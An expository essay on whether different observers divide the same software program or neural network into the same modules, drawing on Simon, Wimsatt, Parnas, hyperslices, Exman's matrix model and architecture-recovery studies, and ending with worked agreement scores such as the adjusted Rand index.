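# Whether Different Observers Find the Same Modules in Software and Neural Networks

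## Modules, observers and what it means for them to agree

A module is a part of a system that someone can understand, change or test largely apart from the rest. Programmers divide software into modules so that one team can rewrite the billing code without reading the search code. Researchers also look for modules in neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, mostly to learn which part of a network does what. A decomposition is a division of a whole system into modules, which may overlap. An observer is whoever makes the division: a developer, an auditor, a user, or an algorithm that one of them runs. Observers differ in their purpose, access to the system and method.

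Different observers can divide the same system into different modules, and often this doesn't matter. But suppose an auditor reports that a certain group of components in a chatbot produces its refusals of dangerous requests, and a regulator relies on the report. If another competent auditor would have chosen a different group, the finding depends partly on the auditor, not only on the chatbot.

Observers may find different modules because they define the word "module" differently. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed its uses and found no universally agreed definition, only the shared minimum that a modular thing can be divided into sub-entities. Different fields add their own requirements. Some require that modules interact little with each other, some that each module specialise in one function, and some that people can reuse, recombine or replace modules. These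 requirements can pick out different parts. For example, a group of components might do exactly one job but depend so heavily on its surroundings that nobody could replace it.

### What there is to divide

Programmers divide their code into named files and functions. These give a reader a place to start, even if the reader would prefer a different division.

A neural network offers much less. Its basic working piece is the unit, also called a neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (a common choice turns every negative sum into zero). In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b computes

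a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result a is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input to the network, while the weights are fixed after training. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 units each and every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, there are a million weights between them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts all of them a little at a time until the network's outputs improve. Designers choose the layers but not what each unit does, and a unit may not have a single function.

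The layers are a decomposition of the network, and any two observers who have its design will agree on where layer 12 ends. They agree because they share that design, which leaves open whether the layer does a job of its own. Bittner and Smith, who work on the formal theory of partitions, note that some partitions create the divisions they draw, as when a commission lays out electoral districts. Two clerks with the same district map will agree about which houses belong to which district, but their agreement is no evidence that the people on the two sides of a line differ.

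### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the usual starting point for asking what would give a system parts that nobody imposed on it. It describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

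Simon put this into a table of numbers, in which the entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. The entry is zero for cubicles without a common wall, large for neighbours in the same room, and small for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall. If one lists the cubicles room by room, the large entries all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible. Over a short time, each part behaves almost independently. Over a long time, each part depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. This long-run property is much of what makes a module useful, because someone working on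 one room needs only a summary of the others.

The modules an observer finds depend on the ε they choose, as Simon's chemical example shows. Covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. With ε just below the strength of a covalent bond, matter divides into molecules. With ε just under 10, molecules held together by hydrogen bonds count as one part. Two chemists who chose these different values would both be right, and the the smaller parts would fit inside the larger ones. Simon conceded that in hierarchies generally, the point at which one stops dividing is "somewhat arbitrary". Astronomers sometimes treat a whole star as an elementary part, and one biologist stops at the cell while another goes on to the protein or the amino acid.

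Simon's scheme has other difficulties that changing the threshold would not resolve. Simon noticed that the economy mostly fits the scheme, but that its consumption subsystem has strong links to most of the others, and he had to loosen his definition to include it. The introduction to a later reprint of *The architecture of complexity* argues more generally that complex systems do not nest like Russian dolls, and that Simon hoped the connections that break the nesting would matter less. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that the 1962 paper left out non-linearity, which makes it doubtful that anyone can separate the influences of interconnected subsystems.

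Non-linearity matters for neural networks because the function f introduces it into every unit. One version of f turns negative sums into zero. On an input where a unit's sum is far below zero, a small change in what reaches the unit has no effect on anything downstream. On another input, where the sum is positive, the same change passes through. The weight between two units is fixed, but the strength of their interaction depends on the input. An observer filling in Simon's table for a network therefore has to decide which inputs to use, a decision that isn't needed for heat flow through a wall.

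Simon also argued that nearly decomposable systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts each, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the watchmaker without subassemblies takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Systems that grow by joining stable pieces should therefore tend to be nearly decomposable. The argument probably has little bearing on trained networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and never leaves a half-built network that could fall apart. Whether a given network has modules in Simon's sense has to be determined by examining it.

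### Granite and the fruit fly

Simon's table records one sort of interaction at a time. In *Complexity and Organization*, written for a 1972 conference and published in 1974, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt took up Simon's paper and proposed a test that requires several descriptions of the same system. An observer divides the system into parts from one theoretical perspective, then from another, and compares where the boundaries fall. The system is descriptively simple if the boundaries coincide and descriptively complex if they do not.

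Wimsatt's simple case was a piece of granite and his complex case a fruit fly. Granite is a mass of interlocking mineral grains, and mapping it by chemistry, density or hardness gives much the same boundaries, because all these properties change where one mineral meets the next. With the fly, anatomy and development give different maps. An adult fly's wing and the upper part of its thorax grow from the same pouch of cells in the larva, while the leg and the lower part of the thorax grow from another. (This example comes from textbook biology, not from Wimsatt.) So the anatomist's "thorax" includes tissue from several of the embryologist's parts, and the "wing pouch" forms tissue in more than one anatomical part. Dividing an organism by function adds to the mismatch. *Parts as proxies* (2014) warns that functional units in organisms do not always coincide with discrete structures, and suggests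 the fight-or-flight response as a function that may spread over the body without following the boundaries between its parts.

Winther argues in *Parts and theories in compositional biology* (2006) that each theoretical perspective has what he calls a partitioning frame, which determines whether structures, processes, mechanisms or functions count as parts. The frame also determines whether something is a part or an interaction between parts. Two careful biologists with different frames can therefore have no common list of parts to compare.

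An older classification by the ecologist Richard Levins, which Wimsatt (2006) quotes at length in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives some reason to expect a neural network to be more like the fly than the granite. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, one can specify each part completely by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the subsystems developed together, and it may be "conceptually difficult to decide what are the really relevant component subsystems". A well-kept program is close to the circuit. A trained network looks closer to the evolved system because its weights all changed together under one pressure, but this is an analogy, and the evidence has to come from networks. For evolved systems, Wimsatt recommended working with several complementary decompositions side by side and tracing how variables in one affect variables in another. On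 that view, disagreement between observers sometimes reflects the nature of the system.

When boundaries do coincide, however, the agreement can be informative. Wimsatt, in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, argues that people rightly trust what they can detect by several independent means, even if each is unreliable, because independent methods tend to fail under different conditions. He calls this robustness. The argument depends on the methods being independent. If two auditors run the same tool with the same settings on the same data, their matching results show only that the tool is repeatable, and any flaw in it will appear in both reports.

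### One language model, three observers

In an invented example, a company builds a language model, a network that produces text, and sells it to shops for answering customers.

The developer divides the model by layers. The model is too large for one computer, so each machine holds a few layers. When something goes wrong in training, the developer wants to know which machine to check. The auditor wants to know what makes the model refuse dangerous requests. With full access to the model's internals, the auditor records activations on a few thousand requests and groups units that respond to the same kinds of request. One group responds to requests the model refuses, one to medical questions, one to small talk and so on, and each has units in nearly every layer. The user, a shop owner, cannot see any units, so they divide the model by what it can be asked to do, such as explaining the returns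 policy or translating a complaint from Spanish, and test each task by typing requests.

Each of the three has a division that suits their job, and none could do that job with either of the others' divisions. The shop owner's modules can't yet be compared with the rest because they are abilities, not sets of units. Someone would first have to find out by experiment which units each ability needs, and whoever ran the experiment would have to make further choices.

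### How decompositions differ, and why

Two decompositions can fail to match in different ways, and it helps to name each one. For example, one observer might divide a network of six units into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}.

Another observer has {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}. This decomposition is a refinement of the coarser one because it only splits the coarser modules into smaller ones. The two chemists with different values of ε differ in this way, and so would the developer and a colleague who cuts every layer in half. This kind of difference does little harm. If the coarse observer finds that removing {1, 2, 3} stops the refusals, the fine observer knows to remove {1, 2} and {3}. Translating from fine to coarse loses detail, since a finding about unit 3 alone becomes a finding about something inside {1, 2, 3}.

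Now suppose the other observer has {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. The two decompositions are cross-cutting, meaning that the modules of each are spread over several modules of the other. The fly's anatomy and development cross-cut, and so do the developer's layers and the auditor's groups. A claim about {1, 2, 3} is a claim about half of each of the other observer's modules, and there may be no sensible way to restate it using those modules.

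Differences in coverage are easier to overlook. An observer may examine {1, 2, 3} closely and leave 4, 5 and 6 unexplained. This does not contradict the observer who has two modules, but a reader may wrongly conclude that nothing happens in the unexplained part. The shop owner in the illustration has never asked the model to write a computer program, so whatever the model uses for programming lies outside all of the shop owner's modules. Real pairs of decompositions often combine these differences, agreeing in one region of a network and cross-cutting in another.

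The most familiar reason observers differ is that they have different purposes. The classic example in software is the pair of decompositions that David Parnas gave for one small program in 1972. Purpose also matters when grouping data. Sun and Guyon cite an argument by von Luxburg and colleagues that no grouping method is best for every field, and that one should judge a grouping by its end use.

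Observers with the same goal can still find different modules if they use different methods or settings. Simon remarked that biologists and physicists usually identify parts by location, while students of society identify groups by who interacts with whom. The two methods mostly give the same results because close neighbours tend to interact strongly. They give different results for nerve cells and telephone wires, which carry strong and specific interactions over long distances. Observers may also choose different thresholds or record activations on different inputs. Access limits the choice of method too, since an observer who cannot see the weights cannot use a method that needs them.

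Results can also differ by chance. Many algorithms for finding modules start from random values or work on a random sample of examples, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Running the algorithm again with another seed may produce different modules. This is easily confused with chance in training the network itself. Two networks trained from different seeds are two systems, so both results may be correct even if the modules differ. The results conflict only if they come from running the algorithm with different seeds on the same network.

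The shape of a disagreement suggests its cause but does not establish it. A changed threshold often produces a refinement, but chance can produce a refinement or any other pattern. The cause matters more than the shape in deciding what an auditor can report. An auditor can report two decompositions that result from different purposes, as long as each is presented with its purpose. If the modules change with the random seed, the auditor should not report either version as a fact about the network.

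For someone who has to check whether a decomposition holds for more than one observer, this suggests an order of work:

1. State who the observers are and what each wants the decomposition for. Do this before anyone has seen a result, because purposes written down afterwards have a way of fitting whatever came out.
2. Obtain the decompositions, all of the same system, and keep a record of methods, settings, data and seeds. At least one observer should repeat the same run with a new seed. Without that repeat nobody can later tell chance from method.
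3. Measure how far the decompositions agree, with a score that suits the question, since some scores penalise a refinement and others let it pass.
4. Find the cause of any disagreement by changing one thing at a time: the seed, then the settings and the method, and the purpose last.
5. Decide what may be reported. A module that turns up under new seeds and under independent methods can go into the report as a property of the system. If it turns up under new seeds but only with one method, the report has to name the method in the same sentence as the module.

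## Why the division of a program depends on its purpose

The effect of purpose on a decomposition is easiest to see in software, because a programmer can divide the same program in two ways and count the drawbacks of each. Parnas (1972) did this with a program that makes an index, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*.

### The index program, divided twice

The program reads a list of lines, such as book titles. It makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end until every word has stood first. "The Dark Tower" also gives "Dark Tower The" and "Tower The Dark". The program then sorts all the shifts alphabetically and prints them, so a reader who remembers only "tower" can look under T. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but asked his readers to treat it as a large project. By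 "module" he meant a responsibility that someone takes on, which need not be a single subprogram.

One of Parnas's decompositions follows the steps of the processing, as a flowchart would. Its Input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each memory cell and keeping a table of where every line starts. Circular Shift uses the stored lines to build another table, with one entry per shift, giving the line and the address of the shift's first character. Alphabetizing produces a sorted version of that table. Output prints the index from the tables, and Master Control calls the other four modules in turn. He mentions small experiments indicating that most programmers would propose roughly this division.

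Parnas's alternative starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Each module hides one such decision from the others, a criterion he called information hiding. A Line Storage module keeps the lines, and other modules can read a character only by calling CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. Only the author of Line Storage has to know how the characters are stored in memory. A Circular Shifter offers a similar function for the shifts. It appears to store every shifted line in full, but it may compute each character only when another module calls the function. An Alphabetizer offers ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order. Input, Output and Master Control remain, but Input now passes its lines to Line Storage.

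Neither decomposition can be produced by subdividing the other's modules. Line Storage collects knowledge that the flowchart decomposition spreads across all its modules, while the new Input module and Line Storage divide the work of the flowchart's Input module between them.

Parnas then listed five decisions that might well change, and worked out which modules a programmer would have to open for each.

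| Decision that changes | Flowchart decomposition | Information-hiding decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | every module | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters into a memory cell | every module | Line Storage |
| Keeping a table of shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
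| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetizing and Output, at least | Alphabetizer |

(For the last change in the flowchart column, Parnas gave no count. He wrote only that it would be difficult, because Output expects a finished index before it starts.)

The information-hiding decomposition handles four of the five changes better and the other equally well. But programmers who use this method first guess what will change and then draw the modules around those guesses, so the result depends on how well they guess. If the program's owner asked for a log of how long each module takes to run, a programmer would have to edit every module in either decomposition. Someone who needs the index only once, for a fixed set of titles, has no changes to prepare for and may well prefer the flowchart decomposition, especially since Parnas conceded that the information-hiding program would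 run much more slowly if programmers implemented it in the ordinary way, with a function call for every character.

Even when the purpose is settled, the criterion can lead to more than one design. In hindsight, Parnas found what he called a design error in his own work. He had specified the order in which the Circular Shifter would deliver the shifts, although no other module needed to know it. This ruled out a version in which the shifter produces the shifts already in alphabetical order, leaving the Alphabetizer with nothing to do.

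Some decompositions are more useful than others, though, because they serve more purposes. In an earlier project, Parnas and his colleagues divided a translator for a small programming notation by the same criterion. They found that the modules suited both a compiler, which translates a whole program before running it, and several kinds of interpreter, which carry out a program as they read it. The same division worked even though the finished translators would have differed greatly. The classical division of a compiler into a part that recognises syntax, a part that generates code and a set of run-time routines would not have suited the interpreters.

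Agreement on how to divide a program does not necessarily show that the division is good. If Parnas was right about most programmers, a survey in 1972 would have found wide agreement on the decomposition that was hard to change. He attributed this choice to training, since programmers learned to begin with a rough flowchart. Agreement that comes from shared training lacks the independence that Wimsatt's argument about robustness requires.

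### Two decompositions, one running program

Parnas also remarked that systems built on his two decompositions could conceivably be "identical after assembly". Assembly is the step that turns the programmer's text into machine instructions. Both programs can use the same algorithms and data layouts, so the remaining difference is the calls to functions such as CHAR. Parnas proposed a tool that would replace each call with a copy of the function's body, which could leave the same instructions that the flowchart programmers produced. He did not build both systems and compare them, but the idea is sound, and compilers now routinely do this kind of copying.

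An engineer who has only the executable can't tell which of the two decompositions its programmers used, because both could produce the same executable. The modules exist in the source text and the documents, which people use to change and understand the program. Parnas added that the people who maintain such a system would need to keep these several representations and a program that maps between them.

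This is a stronger point than the familiar one that two programs with the same outputs can work differently inside, because here every instruction is the same. The executable does not determine which list of changes to care about, but modules are still not a matter of taste. Once someone has written down both decompositions and a list of changes, anyone can check the entries in the table above.

A trained neural network is more like the executable than the source code. It only has to run, and nobody wrote a version of it in which each module hides one design decision. An observer may still find groups of units that interact weakly with the rest, but the weights alone cannot show whether those groups suit the observer's purpose.

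### One grid, stored by row or by column

Parnas compared two decompositions and recommended one. Tarr, Ossher and colleagues (1999), in *N Degrees of Separation*, asked what happens when people need several at the same time. Their example is a set of tools for working with expressions such as 3 + x. The program holds an expression as a tree, in which a "plus" node has branches leading to the 3 and the x. Each kind of node has its own class, a named bundle of data with the functions (methods) that work on the data. The requirements ask for three tools, which evaluate an expression, display it as text and check it for errors. With three kinds of node for illustration, the programmers have nine methods to write:

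| | Number class | Variable class | Plus class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | return the number | look up the value | add the two sides |
| Display | print the digits | print the name | print both sides with a + between |
| Check | is the number well formed? | does the name exist? | are both sides valid? |

The requirements document describes this grid row by row, one tool at a time. An object-oriented language such as Java makes the programmer organize it column by column, one class at a time. Tarr and colleagues called the two symptoms of this mismatch scattering and tangling. Scattering means that one requirement affects many modules. For example, "evaluate" appears in all three classes. Tangling means that one module mixes material from many requirements, such as the Plus class, which contains a piece of each tool.

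Suppose the grid has k classes and t tools. A programmer who stores it by class must edit all k classes to add a tool, but can add a new kind of expression by writing one new class with t methods. A programmer who stores it by tool can add a tool by writing one new module, but must edit all t existing modules to add a new kind of expression. Which division is better depends on whether users will ask for more tools or more kinds of expression.

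In the example, the users ask for tools to save expressions in a database and to check them against various styles of writing. Saving requires new methods in every class, plus extra code inside every existing method that reads or changes a node. For the style checks, the programmers use the standard Visitor pattern, in which each kind of check gets its own class and the node classes need only code to accept it. This moves the checking tools from columns to rows. Tarr and colleagues note that any later change to the kinds of expression will now require extensive changes to the visitors, as we would expect from the grid.

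They called the general problem the "tyranny of the dominant decomposition". A programming language usually lets people divide a program along only one dimension, so the code for anything they care about in the other dimensions ends up scattered across the program. Classes and tools are two such dimensions. Their list also includes the units in which users request changes, the variants for different customers and the parts that run on separate machines. These dimensions overlap, and no single way of dividing the program suits all of them.

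Their remedy was the hyperslice, a set of ordinary modules that contains only the code for one concern. The hyperslice for evaluation has a Number, a Variable and a Plus class, each containing only its evaluation method. Another hyperslice holds the bare tree. Hyperslices may overlap, and a composition rule specifies which pieces of different hyperslices describe the same thing and how to merge them. In the example, the rule is to merge classes with the same name, which yields exactly the classes of the original design.

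So two decompositions can cross-cut completely and still translate into each other without loss, as long as both observers accept the same small pieces, here the nine methods. The translation fails when one piece serves two concerns. Ossher and Tarr (2001) admit in *The Shape of Things to Come* that their tool, Hyper/J, cannot separate concerns that share the body of a single method. A unit in a neural network that responds to several unrelated things would cause the same problem.

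In the 2001 report's example, two departments of one company need to group the same employees differently. The payroll software divides them into researchers, salespeople and regular staff, because the company computes pay differently for each. The human resources department then asks for a system to record skills and evaluations. For that job the important distinction is between managers and everyone else, and a sales manager has more in common with a research manager than with a salesperson. Ossher and Tarr argue that the payroll classes were, and remain, correct for computing pay. They concede that a more general scheme might have served both departments, but say that developers seldom have the time or insight to find one in advance, and that general schemes are often more complicated to use for any particular job.

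Hyper/J let a developer regroup an existing Java program without rewriting it. Three lines could assign the whole personnel package to one concern and then move every method named "position" or "pay" to another, payroll. The pay methods also use employees' names, which belong to the personnel concern, so Hyper/J put an empty placeholder for the name method in the payroll module. The placeholder shows what payroll depends on in the rest of the program, which was hard to see while the code was scattered across the classes.

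AspectJ, a better-known tool of the same period, took a less symmetrical approach. It keeps one class hierarchy as the base and lets programmers write "aspects", separate pieces of code that add behaviour to many classes at once. An aspect could handle the timing log, which neither of Parnas's decompositions could confine to one module. Ossher and Tarr, whose Hyper/J competed with AspectJ, objected that aspects often make no sense without the base, and that all the aspects in a system have to share it. Hyper/J remained a research tool, while AspectJ became an open-source project under the Eclipse Foundation, and Spring, a widely used Java framework, adopted part of its notation. Most programmers still choose one dominant decomposition and accept that some code will be scattered across its modules.

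### A view for each stakeholder

Architects of large systems mostly handle this problem in their documentation. Under the international standard for architecture descriptions, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, an architect first names the stakeholders and their concerns, then describes the system in several views instead of one decomposition meant to suit everyone. Each view follows a viewpoint, a set of conventions that fixes which concerns the view addresses and what kinds of element it may contain. A view for programmers might show source modules, and a view for operators might show machines and their connections.

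The architect also records correspondences, which are relations between elements of different views, such as the billing module running on a particular server. A correspondence rule can require every source module to run on at least one machine, so a reviewer can look for modules with no machine. The architect must also record any known contradictions between views.

The developer, the auditor and the shop owner from the previous section would each get a view of the language model. A table showing which layers contain units from each of the auditor's groups would be a correspondence. The standard lets people record such relations but has no procedure for checking whether they are true.

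### Modules as blocks of a matrix

Not everyone accepts that the modules of a program depend on who is asking. Exman (2015), in *Linear Software Models*, defines them by linear algebra and deliberately keeps development costs and the habits of teams out of the definition. An analyst draws up a table with a column for each structure in the program, such as a class, and a row for each function that the program can perform. An entry is 1 if the structure provides the function and 0 if not. Exman's example is a program that draws shapes:

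| | Circle | Triangle | Shape | Screen | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle calculations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle calculations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move a shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Display | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refresh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ones fall into two square blocks along the diagonal, a 3 × 3 block for geometry and a 2 × 2 block for the screen, with only zeros outside. Exman defines the modules as these blocks. The rows have to be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of other rows, and so do the columns. A basic theorem of linear algebra then guarantees as many rows as columns, because both numbers equal the rank of the matrix. A score measures how close a matrix M comes to the ideal of ones on the diagonal and nothing else:

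diagonality(M) = Σⱼ Mⱼⱼ − Σⱼₖ Mⱼₖ |j − k|.

The first sum is the number of ones on the diagonal. The second, which is subtracted from it, is the total distance of the remaining ones from the diagonal. The shapes program has five ones on the diagonal and three off it, at distances of 2, 1 and 1, so it scores 5 − (2 + 1 + 1) = 1 out of a possible 5.

Requiring every 1 to lie inside a block is attractive because it makes the smallest possible blocks unique. An analyst can find a block by starting with any row, adding every column in which it has a 1, adding every row with a 1 in any of those columns, and continuing until there is nothing new to add. Two analysts who do this with the same table must find the same modules, whatever they want them for.

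But the analysts need to start from the same table, and the expression program shows that this is a big assumption. Take the nine methods in its grid as rows and the three classes as columns, leaving aside any parent class they share. Each method belongs to one class, so each row contains a single 1, and the three rows for the Plus class, for example, are identical. Exman merges identical rows, which reduces the nine rows to three. The result is a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the modules are the classes.

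The tools can also be the columns, each in the form of a hyperslice, because Exman's definition allows a column to stand for a collection of classes. Each method again belongs to exactly one column, but now the three evaluation methods have identical rows. Merging identical rows gives the same matrix as before, with the tools as its modules. Both versions score 3 out of 3, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either. A third analyst might keep the classes as columns and use just "evaluate", "display" and "check" as rows. Every class provides every tool, so every entry is 1 and the program has no modules.

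The analyst's purpose affects the division before the algebra starts. Under Exman's instructions, the analyst takes the lists from the system's requirements and the available components, assumes that certain structures are indivisible even where someone could split them, and may treat two functions as one because they have "closely related meanings". In the expression program, the requirements list tools and the design lists classes, though both documents describe the same system. The analyst must still choose between them, even if, as Exman might reply, requirements belong to the system. An analyst who splits an image classifier according to the classes it outputs makes a similar choice of rows.

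Parnas's index program raises the same problem. Exman reports that the matrices for its "modularizations", in the plural, seem strictly correct. If this holds for both of Parnas's decompositions, a clean matrix does not distinguish the one he recommended from the one he warned against.

Larger programs don't divide neatly into modules. Exman's matrix for NEESgrid, a system for simulating earthquakes, has two 3 × 3 blocks, four single entries on the diagonal and three 1s outside the blocks. Exman leaves open whether such outliers are rare exceptions, whether engineers who knew the systems better could remove them, or whether the theory needs a separate category for these programs. Until this is known, someone has to decide how many outliers to allow when drawing a boundary, much as Simon's chemists had to choose a threshold.

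The matrix is still useful because two people who disagree about the modules can compare their lists of rows and columns instead of arguing indefinitely about the modules themselves. An analyst who publishes the rows and columns along with the blocks gives readers most of what they need to see whose purposes the modules reflect.

### What happens on real programs

The examples so far are small and were chosen to make a point. Research on architecture recovery offers evidence from working software. It aims to reconstruct a program's main modules from its code when the documentation is missing or out of date. A recovery algorithm groups the program's files, and researchers compare the groups with a reference decomposition that people have made and checked.

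Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2013) argued in *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures* that the field needed a collection of ground-truth architectures, because without them nobody could tell how accurate a recovery technique was. Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic (2013) tested six techniques against eight verified ground-truth architectures in *A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques*. Two techniques routinely beat the others, but even the best had "surprisingly low accuracy".

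Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, identify ACDC and ARC as the two leaders, though they use quite different information. ACDC uses dependencies between files. When every path to certain files passes through one other file, it groups them all together. ARC ignores dependencies and groups files by the topics that appear in their names and comments. Lutellier and colleagues tested the same six techniques on five programs and again found low accuracy throughout. Only ACDC consistently did better than k-means, a basic general-purpose method for grouping data.

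Part of the variation comes from which dependencies the algorithm is given. A file can declare that it includes another file without using anything in it, so declared dependencies and real ones differ. In the Chromium web browser, Lutellier and colleagues counted about 1.18 million declared dependencies and about 298,000 real ones. In the command shell Bash, they found only 4 declared dependencies but 1,035 real ones among files other than headers (headers mostly hold declarations). Real dependencies generally gave more accurate results. Two analysts could therefore run the same algorithm on the same program and get different modules because they extracted the dependencies differently.

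Earlier comparisons differ on which technique is best. In one, ACDC performed about as well as a technique called LIMBO. In another, it ranked below a simple clustering method, and in the 2013 comparison it did much better than LIMBO. Lutellier and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the studies used different scores for agreement, which is one reason to examine those scores before trusting any of the rankings.

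The way researchers obtain the references is a reason for some caution in treating low accuracy as a failure by machines to find the modules that people see. Lutellier and colleagues report an average of 107 hours of work per reference for programs of 70,000 to 280,000 lines. Chromium, with nearly 10 million lines, took two years of meetings and messages with its developers. The researchers first showed a Chromium developer the modules that ACDC had found. He told them that most made no sense and suggested starting from the way the project already organised its code. They therefore drafted a reference from the folders and the build files (which specify what the compiler should combine) and corrected it with him. For instance, they had to group by hand two parts that both handle graphics hardware but sat in separate folders.

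A main developer certified the result. For Bash, this was the program's sole maintainer, who had recently written a book chapter on its idealised architecture. These developers know the code better than anyone, but a reference certified by one developer records how that developer divides the program. The Chromium reference also started from the developers' existing arrangement, though Lutellier and colleagues argue that so much manual checking makes the starting point unimportant. They acknowledge that one project might have several valid references and suggest using different researchers and developers to find them, but they produced only one per program.

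Developers also divide a program when they sort its code into folders, and this division need not match the certified one. Lutellier and colleagues studied a part of Hadoop, a data-processing system, that has 52 packages (the folders into which Java programmers sort their classes) but 67 modules in its certified reference.

Šubelj and Bajec (2012), in *Software Systems through Complex Networks Science*, used packages as the standard. They represented Java programs as networks, with classes as points and dependencies as links, and ran four algorithms that look for groups of classes with many links to each other or similar patterns of links. They then scored how well the groups matched the packages, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Scores across six networks ranged from 0.31 to 0.76, and no algorithm was reliably best. The one that scored highest (0.68) on JUNG, a network analysis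 library, scored lowest on Weka, a data-mining program.

The algorithms also found different numbers of modules. In one large part of the Java language's own library, which had 107 packages in the comparison, they found 59, 89, 155 and 192 groups. Some of this variation could come from algorithms splitting the same groups more finely, but the counts and the scores against the packages cannot show whether it does. Šubelj and Bajec consider the differences between the groups and the packages potentially useful, because they may show a developer where to reorganise the code. On that reading, a low score can mean either that the algorithm missed the modules or that the developers divided the code badly.

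If the references reflect their authors' judgement, an algorithm might do better by learning that judgement. *Using Neural Networks to Modularize Software* (Schwanke and Hanson, 1994) describes an assistant that trained a small neural network to match the program's architect in judging which pieces of code were similar, then recommended moving pieces from one module to another. On a data set the paper describes as modest, the assistant classified pieces better than the other methods tested, and it improved further during a field trial on a larger data set. The architect's decisions must therefore have been regular enough for a network to learn. But matching one architect's decisions is no evidence that a second architect would have drawn the same boundaries.

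Language models are the newest observers of source code. In *SAKE*, Santilli (2026) summarises a test by Amalfitano and colleagues in which four models recovered architectures from code. The models did well on broad structure but poorly on fine-grained design patterns and complex relations between classes. In another study that Santilli describes, 14 software engineers questioned GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, about Hadoop's file system. Its answers covered about 59% of what they should have contained, and only about 40% of what it supplied was right. In *ArchAgent*, Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) have a language model produce several views of a program, and they found that giving it dependency information made the result more accurate. A language model that can adopt a stated purpose could conveniently produce many decompositions of one program, but these studies mostly measure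 whether a model is right, which again assumes a reference answer.

A comparison between experts is missing. If two experts with the same purpose divided Chromium independently and their divisions matched closely, the algorithms' low scores would be evidence that the algorithms perform poorly. If the experts matched each other no better than the algorithms match them, the scores would mostly reflect how many ways there are to divide a browser. A reference division of a medium-sized program takes about a hundred hours, so it would be practical to make the comparison on a program of that size.

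## Measuring how far two decompositions agree

Studies of architecture recovery may have ranked the same techniques differently because they used different scores for agreement. The common scores differ in how they treat a refinement, in whether they allow for chance, and in what kinds of module they can compare. An example with eight units is small enough to work through by hand. Three observers divide the units as follows:

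- A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}
- B = {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}
- C = {1, 2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 7, 8}

All three are partitions, meaning that every unit belongs to exactly one module. B refines both A and C, while A and C cross-cut each other. Combining B's four pairs in different ways therefore gives either A or C, much as grouping the nine methods of the expression program in different ways gives either its classes or its tools.

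### Counting pairs of units

The Rand index compares two partitions one pair of units at a time. Eight units make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. A and C each have two modules of four units, and a module of four contains six pairs, so each partition puts 12 pairs together. B has four modules of two, so it puts only 4 pairs together.

| Pairs of units | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Together in both | 4 | 4 |
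| Together in A only | 8 | 8 |
| Together in the other only | 0 | 8 |
| Apart in both | 16 | 8 |

The index is the share of pairs on which the observers agree, whether they both put the units together or both keep them apart:

Rand(A, B) = (4 + 16) / 28 = 0.714

Rand(A, C) = (4 + 8) / 28 = 0.429

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Suppose two observers each sort 1,000 units at random into 100 modules of ten. Each observer puts only 0.9% of the pairs in the same module, so nearly all pairs are apart in both decompositions, which counts as agreement. The two observers would score about 0.98 on average.

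The usual remedy, which *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) gives in general form, is to subtract the score expected by chance and rescale so that a perfect match still scores 1:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score).

For the adjusted Rand index, the standard version of chance keeps the size of every module and shuffles the units among them. If A puts a fraction p of all pairs together and B puts a fraction q together, the expected Rand index is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For A and B this gives (12/28)(4/28) + (16/28)(24/28) = 432/784 = 0.551. For A and C it gives (12/28)² + (16/28)² = 400/784 = 0.510. Writing the Rand scores over the same denominator, 784, makes the rest easy:

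ARI(A, B) = (560 − 432) / (784 − 432) = 0.364

ARI(A, C) = (336 − 400) / (784 − 400) = −0.167

A and B agree better than chance, and A and C slightly worse. The minus sign in the score for A and C means little, because it comes from the small number of units.

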